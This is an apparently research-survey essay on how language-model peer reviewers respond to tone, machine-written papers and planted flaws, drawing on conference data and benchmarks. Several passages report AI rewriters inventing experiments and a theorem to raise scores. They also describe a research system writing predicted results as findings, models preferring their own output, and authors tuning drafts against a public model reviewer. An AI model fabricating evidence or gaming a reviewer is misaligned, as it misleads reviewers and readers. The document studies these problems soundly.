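*The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* reports a survey of researchers. Among those with one published paper in English, about 36–38% of non-native speakers from countries with low or moderate English proficiency said that a journal had rejected a paper of theirs because of its English, compared with 14% of native speakers. Some of them may be wrong about the reason, since an editor can mention the English in a rejection letter when the real objection was to the research.

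The closest evidence on how human reviewers respond to tone comes from a 2024 simulated review that Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite. 125 surgeons each rated ten abstracts, with each abstract randomly shown in a technical, scientific, promotional or dispassionate style. Technical abstracts did best and promotional ones worst. Style accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in recommendations, but that corresponds to a typical shift of about a third in the odds of acceptance. The estimate is very imprecise because the study compared only four styles.

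This result doesn't show how the surgeons would have treated a merely confident paper, because promotional prose differs from prose with few hedges. Feld and colleagues' editors were told to remove needless hedging, but they also changed much else. No published experiment seems to have given human reviewers full papers that differed only in their hedges and boosters, or to have tested people and models on the same rewrites. The economists' 0.4 points is close to the average penalty that models gave for hedging, but the edits, papers and reading times were all different.

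A direct comparison would need only about 800 human reviews, or about 1% of the number ICLR collected in 2026. Feld and colleagues' figures imply that human ratings have a standard deviation of about 2 points. With that much variation, an experiment would need roughly 400 human reviews of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.4-point effect.

### Do human errors cancel out?

Baumann and colleagues argue that automated review would be worse even if people and models were equally sensitive to style. Human reviewers have different biases, so combining several reviews cancels some of those biases. Copies of one model, or models with similar training data, tend to make the same mistakes, so combining their reviews leaves those mistakes in place.

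The argument is easier to assess with a reviewer's score written as

*q* + *b* + *e*

where *q* is the paper's merit, *b* is an error that all the reviewers share and *e* is an error specific to one review. Averaging more reviews shrinks the contribution of *e* and does nothing to *b*. The argument therefore needs human errors to be mostly *e* and model errors to be mostly *b*.

Human reviewers' recommendations also vary a lot for reasons other than the manuscript. *Editorial Peer Reviewers' Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* reports a correlation of only 0.17 between two reviewers' recommendations on the same manuscript. The correlation between one reviewer's recommendations on different manuscripts was 0.23, so how harsh the reviewer was mattered more than which manuscript was under review. Averaging three such reviews raises the reliability to only 3 × 0.17 / (1 + 2 × 0.17)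 ≈ 0.38, so over 60% of the variation in average recommendations still comes from differences between reviews rather than manuscripts.

Baumann and colleagues report that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and 0.15 with human scores. The agreement between AI reviewers does not prove that they share errors, because two excellent reviewers would also agree. Their low correlation with human scores makes shared error more plausible, but noise in the human scores would lower that correlation however the models scored. If a human reviewer is as unreliable as those at the medical journal, even a perfect judge of merit would correlate with that reviewer at only about 0.41 (√0.17).

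They also compared how well average human and AI scores predicted ICLR's decisions on 8,015 papers that had received both kinds of review. When an accepted paper was paired with a rejected one, the accepted paper had the higher human average 82% of the time and the higher AI average 71% of the time. Baumann and colleagues see this as a practical drawback of models producing similar judgments. The gap could also have simpler explanations. Only about a fifth of ICLR's reviews were machine-generated, so the human average usually included more reviews, and area chairs may have given less weight to reviews that looked automated.

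The rewriting experiments are a better test, because they show how different models respond to the same change. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* found that Gemini 3.1 Pro most often gave accepted papers an 8, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 most often gave them a 6. Extra confidence helped with some of the six models Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested but not with others. A mixed panel of models would cancel some of these differences.

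But all six of Macharla Vasu and colleagues' models marked down heavy hedging, and all five reviewers in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* favoured papers that played up their evidence. Averaging a panel's scores would reduce the noise but not these shared biases, so the biases would decide more comparisons. Across the six models, the confident version of a paper scored about 0.40 points above the cautious one on average. If all six reviewed each paper and their noise was independent, the noise in the panel's score would be about 0.30, compared with 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone. The confident version would then score higher about 82% of the time, up from 72% with Claude alone.

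The argument is weakest in its account of people. Baumann and colleagues write that gaming one human reviewer "does not transfer to others", but in Feld and colleagues' study, editing raised the average rating from 30 economists by 0.4 points. An effect that remains after averaging is by definition shared, so human reviewers have a *b* too, at least for good editing.

Authors can find and exploit the shared part more easily when the reviewer is a model. If a conference uses a publicly available model, an author can run 20 drafts through it in an afternoon, average enough reviews of each to separate a real gain from noise, and submit the draft that scores best. Authors can't test drafts on a conference's human reviewers this way. A paper that draws a harsh human reviewer at one conference will also probably get a different reviewer at the next, but if both conferences use the same model, the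 paper will face the same preferences again.

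## Do automated reviewers prefer machine-written papers?

Automated reviewers tend to give machine-written papers slightly higher scores than human-written ones, but it isn't clear that the writing is the reason. There is reason to expect a preference for machine writing, because Laurito and colleagues found that language models prefer descriptions written by language models to other descriptions of the same items (noted in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, 2026). However, machine-written and human-written papers usually differ in much more than their wording.

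Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, compared fully machine-written papers with human-written ones. Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite human-written papers, and Sharma, Joachims and Dean, in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, studied real submissions. The three studies' results differ, largely because they measured different things.

| Study | Machine-written papers | Comparison | Who chose the rating | Difference in rating |
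|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rui Li and colleagues | Wholly generated, with invented results | Human papers on the same topics | A model | +0.14 to +0.33 |
| Baumann and colleagues | Human papers rewritten to answer a review | The same papers before rewriting | A model | +0.45 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Submissions with detectable machine text | Other submissions | A person, often with a model's help | +0.38 extra leniency, near zero between papers of similar quality |

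### Generated papers against human ones

Rui Li and colleagues began with 100 ICLR submissions, ten on each of ten topics such as hallucination and image generation. ICLR had accepted 41 of them. An automated research system took keywords from these human-written papers, searched the literature, chose an idea, designed experiments and wrote papers in ICLR's template. It used DeepSeek-R1 to generate ideas and DeepSeek-V3 to write the text.

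Three models then reviewed both sets using AgentReview, which simulates the whole review process with one model playing every part. Three reviewers score a paper, simulated authors reply, the reviewers score it again, and an area chair adds a score. The final score is the average of these seven scores, and a paper needs a 6 to be accepted.

| Reviewer | Average score, human / generated | Human paper wins | Generated paper wins | Accepted, human / generated |
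|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 / 5.77 | 19% | 47% | 47% / 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 / 5.86 | 19% | 42% | 49% / 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 / 5.79 | 29% | 43% | 47% / 71% |

The remaining pairs tied. With 100 pairs, chance would produce a split as uneven as Gemini's about one time in eight, but it is unlikely to explain the other two. The score differences are small, yet Gemini's difference of 0.14 points accompanied a rise of 24 percentage points in the acceptance rate. All the average scores are just below the acceptance threshold, where a small shift moves many papers across it.

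The system predicted the results in the generated papers and wrote them up as findings instead of running the experiments, which would have been slow and expensive. Rui Li and colleagues capped each predicted improvement at the size of the improvement in the matching human paper, so the generated papers couldn't win by claiming larger gains. But the generated papers can still be tidier, because a model that invents data can make the results on every dataset support the main idea, while real experiments usually produce a few results that don't fit.

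A reviewer who knew where the results came from would reject all of these papers, but the automated reviewers saw only the manuscripts. Human reviewers often have no code to check either, since only about half of the papers accepted at ICLR 2024 released any. The acceptance rates of 56% to 71% therefore show that reviewing the manuscript alone gives little protection against invented results. They are weaker evidence that automated reviewers prefer machine-written prose, because the papers in each pair differ in idea, experiments and results as well as text.

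The choice of subject may explain part of the difference. Some of the human papers expose a failure or risk in existing models, whereas the research system tended to propose something positive. Rui Li and colleagues matched papers about limitations with papers that proposed methods and had the same human rating. GPT-5.5 and Gemini both scored the papers about limitations 0.48 points lower, and DeepSeek scored them 0.31 lower. If none of the generated papers were about limitations, 29% of the human papers would have to be to explain Gemini's whole gap, which is plausible for topics like hallucination and evaluation. Explaining GPT-5.5's whole gap would require an implausible 70%.

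Length doesn't explain the result, since the generated papers were about 17% shorter. They also used a more varied vocabulary, which correlated with higher scores across the whole sample. But that correlation seems to have been calculated on human and generated papers together. If so, anything that distinguishes the two groups would correlate with the score, whether or not the reviewers responded to it.

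### Did people agree with the models?

Rui Li and colleagues checked the 15 pairs in which the generated paper had the largest lead, about 0.8 points on average. Thirteen people with graduate-level training in computer science, including three of the study's co-authors, compared the papers without knowing who had written them. Two of them judged each pair. Overall, the judges chose the human paper 56.7% of the time and the generated one 33.3%.

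The judges preferred the human paper 17 times and the machine-written paper 10 times, with 3 ties. Tossing a coin 27 times would give a split at least that uneven about one time in four, so this is not good evidence that people prefer the human papers. It suggests, though, that they didn't share the models' strong preference in these pairs. The judges saw no figures, references or appendices, which may have made the human papers in particular look less complete.

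The selection of pairs is a bigger problem, because the largest gaps are partly luck (regression toward the mean). Suppose a reviewer has no preference, and the difference between its two scores varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. Among 100 pairs, the 15 largest leads for generated papers would still average about 0.8, and people would disagree with many of them. Nobody checked the 15 largest leads for human papers, where people would probably disagree just as often.

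The check can't rule out that the generated papers were stronger, although Rui Li and colleagues argue that it does, because it covers the pairs in which the models were most likely to be wrong and leaves out the other 85. A random sample would have been a much better test.

### Human papers rewritten by a model

Rewriting a human paper comes closer to isolating the effect of the writing, because it keeps the idea and, in principle, the results. Rui Li and colleagues had a model polish human papers paragraph by paragraph and told it to preserve the content. After it polished 40% of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This gain is about as large as the score gap between the human and generated papers, so the writing could in principle explain most of that gap. But the polishing may also have changed some claims, as rewriters did in other experiments.

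Baumann and colleagues rewrote papers more aggressively. They gave a model the LaTeX source of each of 60 ICLR 2026 papers, along with an automated review and its score, and had it rewrite the paper once to raise that score. They used four sets of instructions, one of which also asked for wording that would sway an automated reviewer. They tested each set with two rewriters (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewers (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5), for a total of 24 conditions. Scores rose significantly in nearly every condition, by 0.45 points on average.

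The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did. This is consistent with self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own text, or text from similar models, above other text of equal quality. Three reviewers are too few to say much about self-preference, though.

A rewriter given the reviewer's objections can change a paper's content as well as its prose. Baumann and colleagues inspected five papers whose scores rose by at least a point after rewriting. Most changes were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts and longer accounts of the contributions. But one rewrite added a section of experiments with invented accuracy figures, another added a theorem with no proof in the original, and some offered interpretations that the actual results didn't support.

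Baumann and colleagues call this "paper laundering" and describe the rewrites as cosmetic. They are right that the science didn't improve, but an invented experiment isn't cosmetic. A reviewer who believes it has good reason to raise the score, so some of the 0.45 points may be a response to false evidence. The five inspected papers can't show how much, because they came from those with the largest gains.

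The rise in scores after rewriting also doesn't fit a simple reward for confidence. On average, the rewriter added 52 hedging words to each paper and removed 29, a net gain of 23, compared with a net gain of only about 10 words of emphasis, such as "strong" and "robust". Heavy hedging lowered scores in controlled tests, but the cautious versions in those tests had far more added hedges than the rewrites did. Some of the rewriter's new hedges may also have addressed a complaint about overclaiming.

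Baumann and colleagues found that rewriting made papers more alike. The average similarity between papers, measured by embedding their abstracts and introductions, rose from 0.497 to 0.529. Embeddings respond to wording as well as ideas, so this rise doesn't show that the ideas converged. In *LLM-REVal*, polishing also moved several features of the human papers' language towards those of the generated ones.

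### Does any machine rewrite help?

In the experiments on tone and framing, many model rewrites did not raise the score much, which is evidence that reviewers don't simply like machine prose. Neither the native-sounding nor the non-native-sounding rewrites from Macharla Vasu and colleagues scored much above the originals with any reviewer, and the vocabulary changes in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* made almost no difference on average.

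Those rewriters had no review to answer and no instruction to raise the score. The gains that Baumann and colleagues found therefore probably came more from targeting the reviewer than from using a machine to write the text. The polishing result in *LLM-REVal* is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Many recent submissions presumably contain machine-polished text already, so comparing them with a machine rewrite doesn't cleanly separate human from machine prose.

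A model may also favour its own work for reasons that have little to do with prose. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI grades models on tasks from its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round, none of six recent models met the standard the group expects of employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work.

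So some of the strongest models still prefer their own output, though not necessarily for its style. A model that picks a weak research plan because it looks promising will probably also rate that plan highly as a judge, whatever its wording. The finding also comes from workplace tasks rather than paper reviews, so we can't use it to estimate how many points a machine-written paper would gain.

### Machine text at real conferences

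At real conferences, nobody knows for certain which papers and reviews a model helped to write. Sharma and colleagues collected over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML and estimated the share of machine text in each document. Their method relies on language models using some words more often than people do. It treats a document as a mixture of human and machine vocabulary and finds the mixture that makes the document's words most likely. They counted a document as machine-assisted if the machine share exceeded 15%, which was true of 3.3% of papers and 26.7% of reviews in the latest ICLR data.

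A machine-assisted review is not the same as an automated one. A person submitted it under their own name and may have changed or ignored whatever the model suggested. These are the average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025:

| | Human review | Machine-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| Machine-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

Machine-assisted reviews were kinder to both kinds of paper, but kinder by an extra 0.38 points when the paper was machine-assisted too. Sharma and colleagues estimated this extra leniency with a regression:

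rating = *b₀* + *b₁P* + *b₂R* + *b₃PR* + research area + noise

Here *P* is 1 for a machine-assisted paper and 0 otherwise, and *R* is 1 for a machine-assisted review and 0 otherwise. *b₂* is the effect of a machine-assisted review on a human paper's rating. For a machine-assisted paper the effect is *b₂* + *b₃*, so *b₃* is the extra leniency that machine-assisted reviews show towards machine-assisted papers. The estimate of *b₃* was 0.38, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.53.

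The regression adjusts for research area but still compares different papers, so *b₃* can be positive without any favouritism. Machine-assisted reviews rated weak papers about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, and this gap shrank as paper quality rose. Machine-assisted papers were also weaker on average. Of these papers, 52% received a rating of 3 or lower from the human reviewer set aside to measure quality, compared with 28% of other papers.

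Suppose machine-assisted reviews add 0.45 points to every weak paper, whoever wrote it, and nothing to the rest. The average bonus is then

- machine-assisted papers: 0.52 × 0.45 ≈ 0.23
- other papers: 0.28 × 0.45 ≈ 0.13

Leniency alone produces an apparent favouritism of about 0.1 points. This is well below the regression's estimate of 0.38, which other differences between the papers probably inflated.

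To remove those differences, Sharma and colleagues compared the ratings within each of 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review. The extra leniency fell to 0.10 points (*p* = 0.058), about what leniency towards weak papers would produce. They then repeated the comparison among papers of similar quality. From the weakest group to the strongest, the extra leniency was +0.04, +0.08, −0.09 and +0.37. None was significant, and the last is based on only 29 machine-assisted papers. The four figures average 0.05 when weighted by the number of machine-assisted papers in each group.

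Sharma and colleagues conclude that the apparent favouritism is spurious. That is probably right for an effect as large as 0.38, but the data do not rule out a smaller one. If the difference between the two kinds of review has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across papers, the margin of error on the 0.05 is about ±0.16. When they ran the regression separately for each quality group, *b₃* was also positive in every group, and for papers rated 5 or 6 it was about 0.5 and statistically significant. Those regressions again compare different papers, so the comparison within papers deserves more weight.

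Human reviewers may account for some of the original gap too. Among the weakest papers, they rated machine-assisted ones about a point lower than others. Those papers may have been worse in ways that a single rating doesn't capture, or the reviewers may have noticed the machine text and disliked it. In either case, a reviewer who used a model could appear to favor machine-assisted papers just by rating them less harshly.

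### Leniency without favouritism

Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o review 540 ICLR papers by itself. Its ratings exceeded the human ones by 2.25 points for machine-assisted papers and 1.62 for the others. Score compression can produce this 0.63-point difference without any favouritism, since GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7. People rated machine-assisted papers about one point lower than the others, so identical scores for all papers would have produced a difference of about one point. GPT-4o therefore probably rated the machine-assisted papers slightly lower. Among accepted papers, where human ratings of the two groups were similar, the difference was close to zero at all three conferences.

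Other automated reviewers are also lenient, though to different degrees. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by people.

It is less clear that models cause the leniency in the conference data. For papers with the same scores, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher when the area chair's report contained machine-written text. But when Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 papers, it accepted 19% of them, while the area chairs had accepted 47%. So the chairs evidently weren't just following a model's verdict. Lenient chairs may be more likely to use models, or chairs may use models mainly to write up acceptances.

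ICML's experiment avoids this problem because it randomly assigned reviewers to a policy that allowed them to use a language model or one that didn't. Across 940 papers with at least one reviewer randomly assigned to each policy, Kim and colleagues found that ratings were 0.002 points higher on a six-point scale under the permissive policy (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.07).

The experiment can't rule out the quarter-point leniency seen at ICLR, because the policies changed only some reviewers' behaviour. A text detector classified 48% of a sample of reviews written under the ban as human-written, compared with 35% of those written under the permissive policy. The policy therefore changed how about 13 in 100 reviews were written. If a model's help raised a rating by half a point, the two groups' average ratings would differ by only about 0.06 points, which is inside the interval.

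Kim and colleagues also don't test for favouritism towards machine-written papers, because they randomized the reviewers' policy and did not separate these papers from others. They could look for it by running the detector on the 940 papers and comparing the policy's effect on the two groups, but the policy affected so few reviews that the estimate would be very imprecise.

### Why the studies disagree

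The findings are compatible if automated reviewers respond to what a model can put into a paper, such as tidy results and answers to likely objections, rather than to machine authorship itself. The generated papers in *LLM-REVal* and the rewrites by Baumann and colleagues had these advantages. The machine-assisted papers at ICLR mostly didn't, and human reviewers gave them an average score of only 4.15. These papers were presumably human research projects with some machine text, which can make a weak study more fluent but doesn't give it cleaner results.

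Human involvement in the conference reviews matters too. GPT-4o, reviewing without human involvement, rated human-written papers 1.62 points higher than human reviewers did, while people who used a model rated them only 0.25 points higher. If human involvement weakens a preference for machine-written papers in the same proportion, GPT-5.5's gap of 0.33 points would shrink to about 0.05. The comparison between papers of similar quality found a gap of that size, which is far too small for those data to distinguish from zero. The match is partly luck, since the models and papers differ, but it shows that a null result at conferences doesn't contradict a real preference in fully automated review.

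Detection errors would also make human-written and machine-written papers look more alike than they are. The method that Sharma and colleagues used took its machine vocabulary from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so it probably missed many papers written with other models or edited carefully by their authors, and counted them as human. These may include the most skilful machine-written papers, which are the most likely to score well with an automated reviewer.

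## Do planted flaws change the review?

A reviewer that favours confident prose could still be useful if it penalised bad research much more heavily than hedging. Suppose heavy hedging lowers a paper's score by 0.4 points and a broken argument lowers it by 2. A sound, hedged paper then scores 1.6 points higher than an unsound, confident one, and presentation decides only between papers of similar merit. If the reviewer misses the broken argument, it has little besides presentation to judge by, and the unsound paper scores 0.4 points higher.

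To measure this, experimenters plant a flaw in a paper, leave the rest of the writing alone and check whether the review changes.

### Breaking one link in the argument

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, ran the most carefully controlled version of this experiment. They treat a paper's argument as a hierarchy in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support a finding, which is what the paper claims to contribute. A finding is sound only if all its conclusions are sound and together are enough to support it, and the same rule links conclusions to results. The experiment breaks only the links from results up to findings, because a reviewer can check those using the paper alone, whereas judging the method takes outside knowledge.

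GPT-4o-mini extracted this hierarchy from 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing. It then damaged the support for each paper's most important finding in up to three separate versions:

- It overstated the finding, for instance by turning a correlation into a cause or dropping a condition.
- It added a result to a conclusion that none of the paper's experiments had produced.
- It weakened or negated a result but kept the conclusion that rested on it.

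One paper presents a language model for spoken conversation. The original version claims that the model beats text-only baselines and earlier speech models. The altered version claims that "the proposed method outperforms all existing models". The experiments are the same, so they no longer support the claim.

Dycke and Gurevych also made harmless versions of the papers by switching sentences between active and passive voice, swapping American and British spelling, adding a few language mistakes, or moving tables and captions. They made 391 broken versions and 540 harmless ones.

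The harmless versions are necessary because almost any edit changes a review. Dycke and Gurevych pooled the comments from the reviews of an original and its harmless version, and only 27% to 57% of them appeared in both reviews, depending on the reviewer. Without the harmless versions, an experimenter would have seen large changes between the reviews of the original and broken papers and might have attributed them to the flaws.

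They tested 12 reviewers. Most were general models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 given a simple review prompt, one was a group of agents that discuss the paper, and two were models trained on real reviews. For each reviewer, they tracked the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive comments and the overall rating. Broken logic did not change any of these measures for any reviewer significantly more than harmless edits did.

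Measures that are too crude to register a good review would give the same null result. To rule this out, Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial reviewer that always knows about the flaw. It paraphrases GPT-4o-mini's review of the original paper, and when the logic is broken it also adds a comment about the flaw and lowers the rating. The test detected this reviewer's response on all three measures. They compared the sizes of the responses with

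*z* = |mean change after broken logic − mean change after harmless edits| / standard deviation of changes after harmless edits

The artificial reviewer's *z* averaged 1.70 over the three measures. The highest average for a real reviewer was 0.13, and the other 11 real reviewers averaged between 0.02 and 0.08.

### What the null result leaves open

The artificial reviewer notices every flaw, so it shows that the test can detect a perfect reviewer but not that it can detect a mediocre one. With 391 broken and 540 harmless versions, the standard error of the difference, in the same units as *z*, is roughly

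√(1/391 + 1/540) ≈ 0.07

An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.19 here. Correcting for the number of reviewers tested, as Dycke and Gurevych did, raises this threshold. If a reviewer notices one flaw in eight and takes off half a point each time, its average rating falls by 0.06 points. If harmless edits move ratings with a standard deviation of 0.7, *z* is only 0.09, and the experiment would probably miss the effect. The result therefore rules out a reliable response to broken logic, but reviewers may still respond to it occasionally.

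The edits were also small, averaging 2.6 per broken version, and some hardly matter. One lowers ChatGPT's consistency score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807, which a reasonable reviewer might ignore. Three researchers checked 92 of the altered papers and judged that 90% of the edits made the paper less sound, but they agreed only slightly better than chance on this question (0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement). Claims to outperform "all existing models" probably get past many human reviewers too. No human reviewers took part, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better.

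A serious flaw in a real paper can undermine every result instead of a sentence or two, so Dycke and Gurevych go too far in arguing that a reviewer unaffected by these flaws will also fail on real papers. Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, gave six models a published paper that reported 99% accuracy at recognising gestures. The data came from only six people, who apparently appeared in both the training and the test data, a form of leakage that inflates accuracy. All six models identified the problem. However, the prompt asked them whether the results were free of this kind of leakage, and Varga did not give them a sound paper for comparison, so a model that finds leakage everywhere would have done just as well.

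### Errors that the rest of the paper contradicts

Alharbi's *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* tests only whether the review mentions the error. It planted 145 errors in 55 submissions to ICLR 2026 and left the contradicting evidence in place, so a careful reader could find each one. For example, an abstract might claim a 2.5-fold speed-up while the results section still reports 2.25. The reviewers were Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, two open-weight models that can read images. A judge model counted an error as detected only if the review identified where it was and what was wrong.

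With an ordinary review prompt, Pixtral-Large and Qwen detected 12.1% of the errors. Adding an instruction to cross-check claims raised this to 22.2%. Pixtral-Large did best on statistical claims such as "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)", catching about 70% of them, perhaps because the contradiction lies within one sentence. Qwen caught 17% to 28% of these. Neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy falls with depth in a paper whose tables show it rising. Catching these requires comparing two distant parts of the paper.

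Human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4, borderline papers 5.4 and clear acceptances 6.8, while the two models, reading text alone, gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2. Alharbi did not report whether the planted errors lowered ratings, but a model that rates clear rejections and clear acceptances almost the same is unlikely to lower a paper's rating for one wrong number.

Supplying the figures cut detection of the planted errors from 11% to 6% with Qwen and from 18% to 14% with Pixtral-Large, even though some of the errors were false descriptions of a figure. Both models' ratings rose. Neither model reliably checked a claim against the image, and half of the text-only reviews described figures that the model had never received. A higher rating could be fair if figures gave the reviewer more evidence, but these models seem to have treated them more as presentation than as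 evidence. It is unclear why detection fell, but the images make the input longer, which may make it harder for a model to compare distant passages.

Pixtral-Large also proposed the errors and judged the reviews, which is not ideal, although Alharbi rechecked 63 of its verdicts and agreed with 92%. Both reviewers are well behind the strongest models of 2026, and results for stronger models look very different.

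### Stronger models find many more errors

In the earliest test of this kind, Liu and Shah (2023) put one error into each of 13 short papers. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that in this test GPT-4 struggled to find the errors when asked to review the papers and did better when asked to look for errors. In February 2025, *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis* tracked ratings instead of comments and found that they barely changed when key details of a paper's method were removed.

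Several larger benchmarks have followed:

- *FLAWS* contains 713 altered versions of ICML 2025 papers. In each one, a model has inserted an error that undermines a central claim. The reviewer has to point to the faulty passage.
- Biswas and colleagues, who built AAAI's review system, tested it on 783 altered versions of AAAI 2025 papers. They planted technical errors as well as flaws in the story, the presentation and the claimed significance.
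- SPOT, the benchmark introduced in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), uses real errors that the authors or a retraction notice have confirmed. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, ran that tool, which ICML had offered to authors, on 29 of SPOT's errors in proofs and equations.
- Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, ranging from typos to blatant contradictions.
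- Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers.

| Benchmark | Reviewer | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | GPT 5, up to ten guesses | 39% |
| Biswas and colleagues | Single review prompt | 43% |
| | Full AAAI system | 64% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, single call | 55% |
| | Google's tool | 90% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 61% astrophysics, 64% machine learning |
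| | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 12% astrophysics, 11% machine learning |
| Litvak | GPT-5.5 | 71% |

Litvak also cites a separate benchmark from June 2026, covering eight subject areas, in which the best system found 71.6% of the planted errors.

### Why the rates differ so much

The share of errors Gemini 3.1 Pro finds depends heavily on its instructions. When Jayaram and colleagues asked it for a detailed error report, it found 55% of the errors in proofs and equations. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave it a one-sentence request for a journal referee's report, it found 2% of the mathematical errors in astrophysics papers and 11% of those in machine learning papers. With 978 lines of instructions on what to check, it found 45% in astrophysics and 62% in machine learning. The two studies used different errors and grading, but Zubeldia and colleagues tested both prompts on the same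 papers and errors, so the change in instructions explains the improvement.

GPT-5.5 depended much less on the long instructions. They left its overall detection rate in astrophysics almost unchanged at 61% and raised its rate in machine learning from 64% to 81%. Apparently some models check a paper's claims when asked only for a review, and others mostly don't. Automated research systems and conference experiments usually ask for a complete review with scores, so the results for ordinary prompts better indicate how those reviewers behave.

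Detection also depends on the type of error. In Litvak's experiment, the pooled comments from all systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that its authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. The remaining text contains nothing false, so the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. Misreported citations are also hard to catch, because the evidence is in another paper. With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 22% of them in astrophysics and Claude Opus 4.7 found 9%. Skepthical, a system built by Zubeldia and colleagues that retrieves the cited papers, found 47%.

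Dycke and Gurevych offer a related explanation for why their result is much worse than some earlier results, which include a detection rate of about 40% for GPT-4o-mini. They argue that many earlier tests used errors a model can recognise from memory, such as a wrong version of a well-known formula. Noticing that a conclusion goes slightly beyond a paper's results takes reasoning about that paper.

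Benchmark designers also choose how hard their errors are. Xi and colleagues had each model look for the errors it had inserted, and discarded the ones it found. GPT 5 found 53% of its own errors that remained at that step, so its score of 39% is for unusually hard errors. The models found nearly all of Litvak's first set of errors, so he replaced them with subtler ones. We therefore can't infer from these percentages what share of the errors in ordinary submissions a reviewer would catch, and nobody knows what mix of errors those submissions contain.

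Newer and larger models generally do better. On the papers from Zubeldia and colleagues, a small open-weight model trained on conference reviews found less than 2% of the errors. The detector from *PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which is designed to find errors, found less than 3%. It runs on a 14-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. In Litvak's test, however, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught more errors (60) than Claude Opus 4.8 (52).

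Progress on SPOT is harder to measure. The best model in 2025 found 21% of the recorded errors, and a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% in 2026. Some of the improvement comes from the grading, because the original grader accepted only close matches to the recorded errors, while Jayaram and colleagues also accepted equivalent descriptions. The 21% also appears to cover the whole benchmark, which includes many duplicated figures.

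### Counting false alarms

A reviewer can raise its detection rate by making more criticisms. In *FLAWS*, models could list up to ten suspect passages, and GPT 5 typically listed nine while Gemini 2.5 Pro listed four. GPT 5 found 39% of the errors and Gemini 20% over their full lists, but they found 19% and 16% in their first three guesses, so most of GPT 5's lead came from its later guesses.

Litvak did not measure false alarms, but his counts show a similar pattern. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 planted errors, or about one for every seven comments. Claude Opus 4.8 made 227 comments and caught 52, or about one for every four. The remaining comments aren't necessarily wrong, because the original papers had flaws of their own.

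Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a reviewer that raises ten issues per run and has a 10% chance each time of finding a paper's critical error. Ten independent runs would have a 65% chance of finding it (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but a person would then have to read about 100 issues to pick it out.

Zubeldia and colleagues counted false alarms by running the reviewers on unaltered papers and having other models and programs check the objections. For most systems, less than 10% of the objections were clearly false. Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of these were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. False alarms are hard to count in papers with real rather than planted errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* points out that a retracted paper may contain further errors that nobody has recorded, so a correct objection can look like a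 false alarm.

A reviewer that complains about overclaiming in every paper will sometimes match a planted overclaim, and a detection benchmark will count this as a success. Dycke and Gurevych's comparison with harmless edits gives it no credit, because the reviewer makes the same complaint about the harmless version. This is another reason their result looks so much worse than the detection rates, and it means those rates somewhat overstate how much the reviews respond to the flaws.

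### What conference participants reported

Evidence from people who received machine reviews is more favourable. At AAAI's 2026 meeting, Biswas and colleagues asked authors and committee members to rate their agreement with statements about individual reviews from −2 to 2. The machine reviews averaged 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors, their largest advantage across the nine questions. Respondents also thought the machine reviews were more likely to contain technical errors themselves (by 0.22 points) and to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38).

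The survey was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews came from a machine. Authors favoured those reviews more than committee members did, possibly because the machine reviews carried no scores and so threatened their papers less. Of the committee members who responded, 47% agreed that the machine review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught.

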